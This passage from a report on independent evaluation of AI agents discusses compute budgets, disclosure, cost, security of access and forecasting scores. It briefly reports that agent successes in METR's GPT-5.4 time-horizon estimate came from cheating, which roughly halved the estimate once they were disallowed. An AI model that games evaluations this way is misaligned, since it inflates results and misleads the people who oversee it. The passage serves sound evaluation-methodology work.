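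The disclosure row follows OpenAI's playbook closely. OpenAI asks evaluators to report the turns, tokens, attempts, running time and cost they allowed, the scaffold, and the checks for cheating. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* repeats the main items. The list of excluded runs matters because excluding runs can change the result by a factor of two. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once reviewers disallowed successes that came from cheating.

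Developers in the EU could revisit the numbers when they update their model reports under the Code of Practice. Measure 7.6, as the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act reproduces it, commits signatories to update their report on a model if an increase in inference compute or access to new tools materially undermines their reasons for judging its risks acceptable. They also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, so a minimum configuration that expires after six months would fit that schedule.

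### Cost and computing power

Repeatedly doubling the budget is expensive. In the worked example, going from 40 million to 80 million tokens extends 240 unfinished runs and costs up to $7,680, for four more successes. A developer would usually cover this cost for a pre-release evaluation, but a university group testing a public model would have to find the money itself.

Such a group can save some of it by ending hopeless runs early. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a program that learns from other agents' past runs to predict how a run will end, and stops the run once the evidence is strong. On SWE-bench Verified, the program halted about 35% of runs with 95% accuracy, saved roughly a third of the input tokens, and shifted each agent's score by 1.1 points on average. That shift is as large as the gain from the last doubling in the example. A predictor trained on older agents may also stop runs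 that a newer model would have solved late.

Running fewer tasks can change an evaluation's verdict. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replays completed benchmarks to find how many tasks an evaluator needs to reach the full benchmark's verdict on two agents. On AppWorld 15% of the tasks were enough, on SWE-bench Verified it took 90%, and on SWE-bench Lite even 95% was not enough. Running the cheapest tasks first can miss the evidence altogether. Evaluators who want to economise should therefore state the error they will accept and test until they meet it, instead of running a fixed share of the tasks.

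Tokens may not be the largest expense. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A minimum configuration would not remove that expense, but a common fund might cover it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes that the leading developers pay into such a fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. The money would still come from the companies under test, but an evaluator would depend less on any one of them.

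Developers may have little computing power to spare just before a launch. The stopping rule limits the load by ending tests like HealthBench early, where extra tokens add almost nothing. Developers can also schedule a batch for quiet hours if they know its size in advance. Staff time may be scarcer than chips, and Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with evaluators and using standard terms to shorten the negotiation.

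### Security and confidentiality

Most items in the table require only what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, in which the evaluator sends requests and reads the replies. More tokens or a higher request rate reveal little about how the developer built the model. The dangerous item is a version of the model without safeguards, which a dishonest evaluator or a thief could use to plan an attack. A longer access window keeps the keys active for longer, and attackers have already stolen one of METR's keys.

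Charnock and colleagues propose measures that other industries use with auditors, such as accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person needs, and records of who did what. They think these would probably contain the risk, but did not test them on AI evaluations. The measures take the developer some work, but a shorter test or a smaller token budget would be a poor substitute, because a thief would need only a few hours with an unfiltered model.

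According to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute favours openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding hazardous datasets and ways around safeguards. By that standard, evaluators can safely publish a capability curve and a list of limits. If a developer wants to hide its best scaffold from competitors, the report can give the score and say that the method is confidential.

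### Comparing models that had different treatment

If each evaluator tunes its own scaffold and sets its own budget, a difference between two scores may come from those choices rather than from the systems tested. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing generations of models under the same protocol and over the same wide range of budgets. OpenAI's playbook recommends the strongest credible setup for claims about the most a system can do, and a shared setup for claims that one system beats another.

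An evaluator can use tuned runs to measure what each model can do and plain runs to compare models, without doubling the compute. A second set of 355 runs in a plain, shared scaffold, at 5 million tokens each, would use at most 1.8 billion tokens, about 6% of what the main batch could use.

Running an older model through every new setup also helps. In its 2024 guidelines, METR advises testing the whole procedure on a reference model to see whether the score is reasonable. It also re-evaluated earlier models when it enlarged its suite and changed its software.

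### Budgets no real user would spend

Few people will pay for an 80-million-token attempt at one task, which is a good reason not to publish only the score at that budget. A full curve of scores across budgets lets a reader with $5 and a reader with $5,000 each find the score that applies to them, and McFadyen and colleagues note that the low-budget end is informative about attackers with few resources. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, that developers' safety frameworks should account for realistic use of large amounts of compute. AISI adds that falling prices put such budgets within more people's reach, so the high-budget end of this year's curve may describe ordinary use fairly soon.

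The largest budgets could still become too expensive to test routinely, and AISI is working on ways to forecast their results from cheaper runs. The invented table shows why this is hard. An evaluator who had stopped at 20 million tokens would have seen gains of 5.9 and 4.2 points. If each further doubling added about 5 points, the forecast for 80 million would be 40%. If each gain shrank in the same proportion as the last, it would be 35%. The actual figure is 33.5%. For a claim that a model is safe, the evaluator should use the higher forecast, even though it was less accurate here.

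A forecast also depends on whether an agent's risk of failure changes as it works. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. He later concluded from time-horizon data that the risk falls as the task goes on. If so, agents that have worked for a long time without failing should do well with more tokens. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a time-horizon curve mixes many tasks, so it cannot support that conclusion.

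Suppose half the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at every step and the other half 10%. The average risk starts at 5.5%. After twenty steps, most of the runs still going are on the easier tasks, and their average risk is about 2.2%, although the risk on each task never changed. A drop in the average could also mean that risk falls as a run goes on, which would lead to a different forecast for long runs. An evaluator can tell the two explanations apart only by running the same tasks repeatedly, so the five runs per task are worth keeping even when a design with fewer would estimate the average score equally well.
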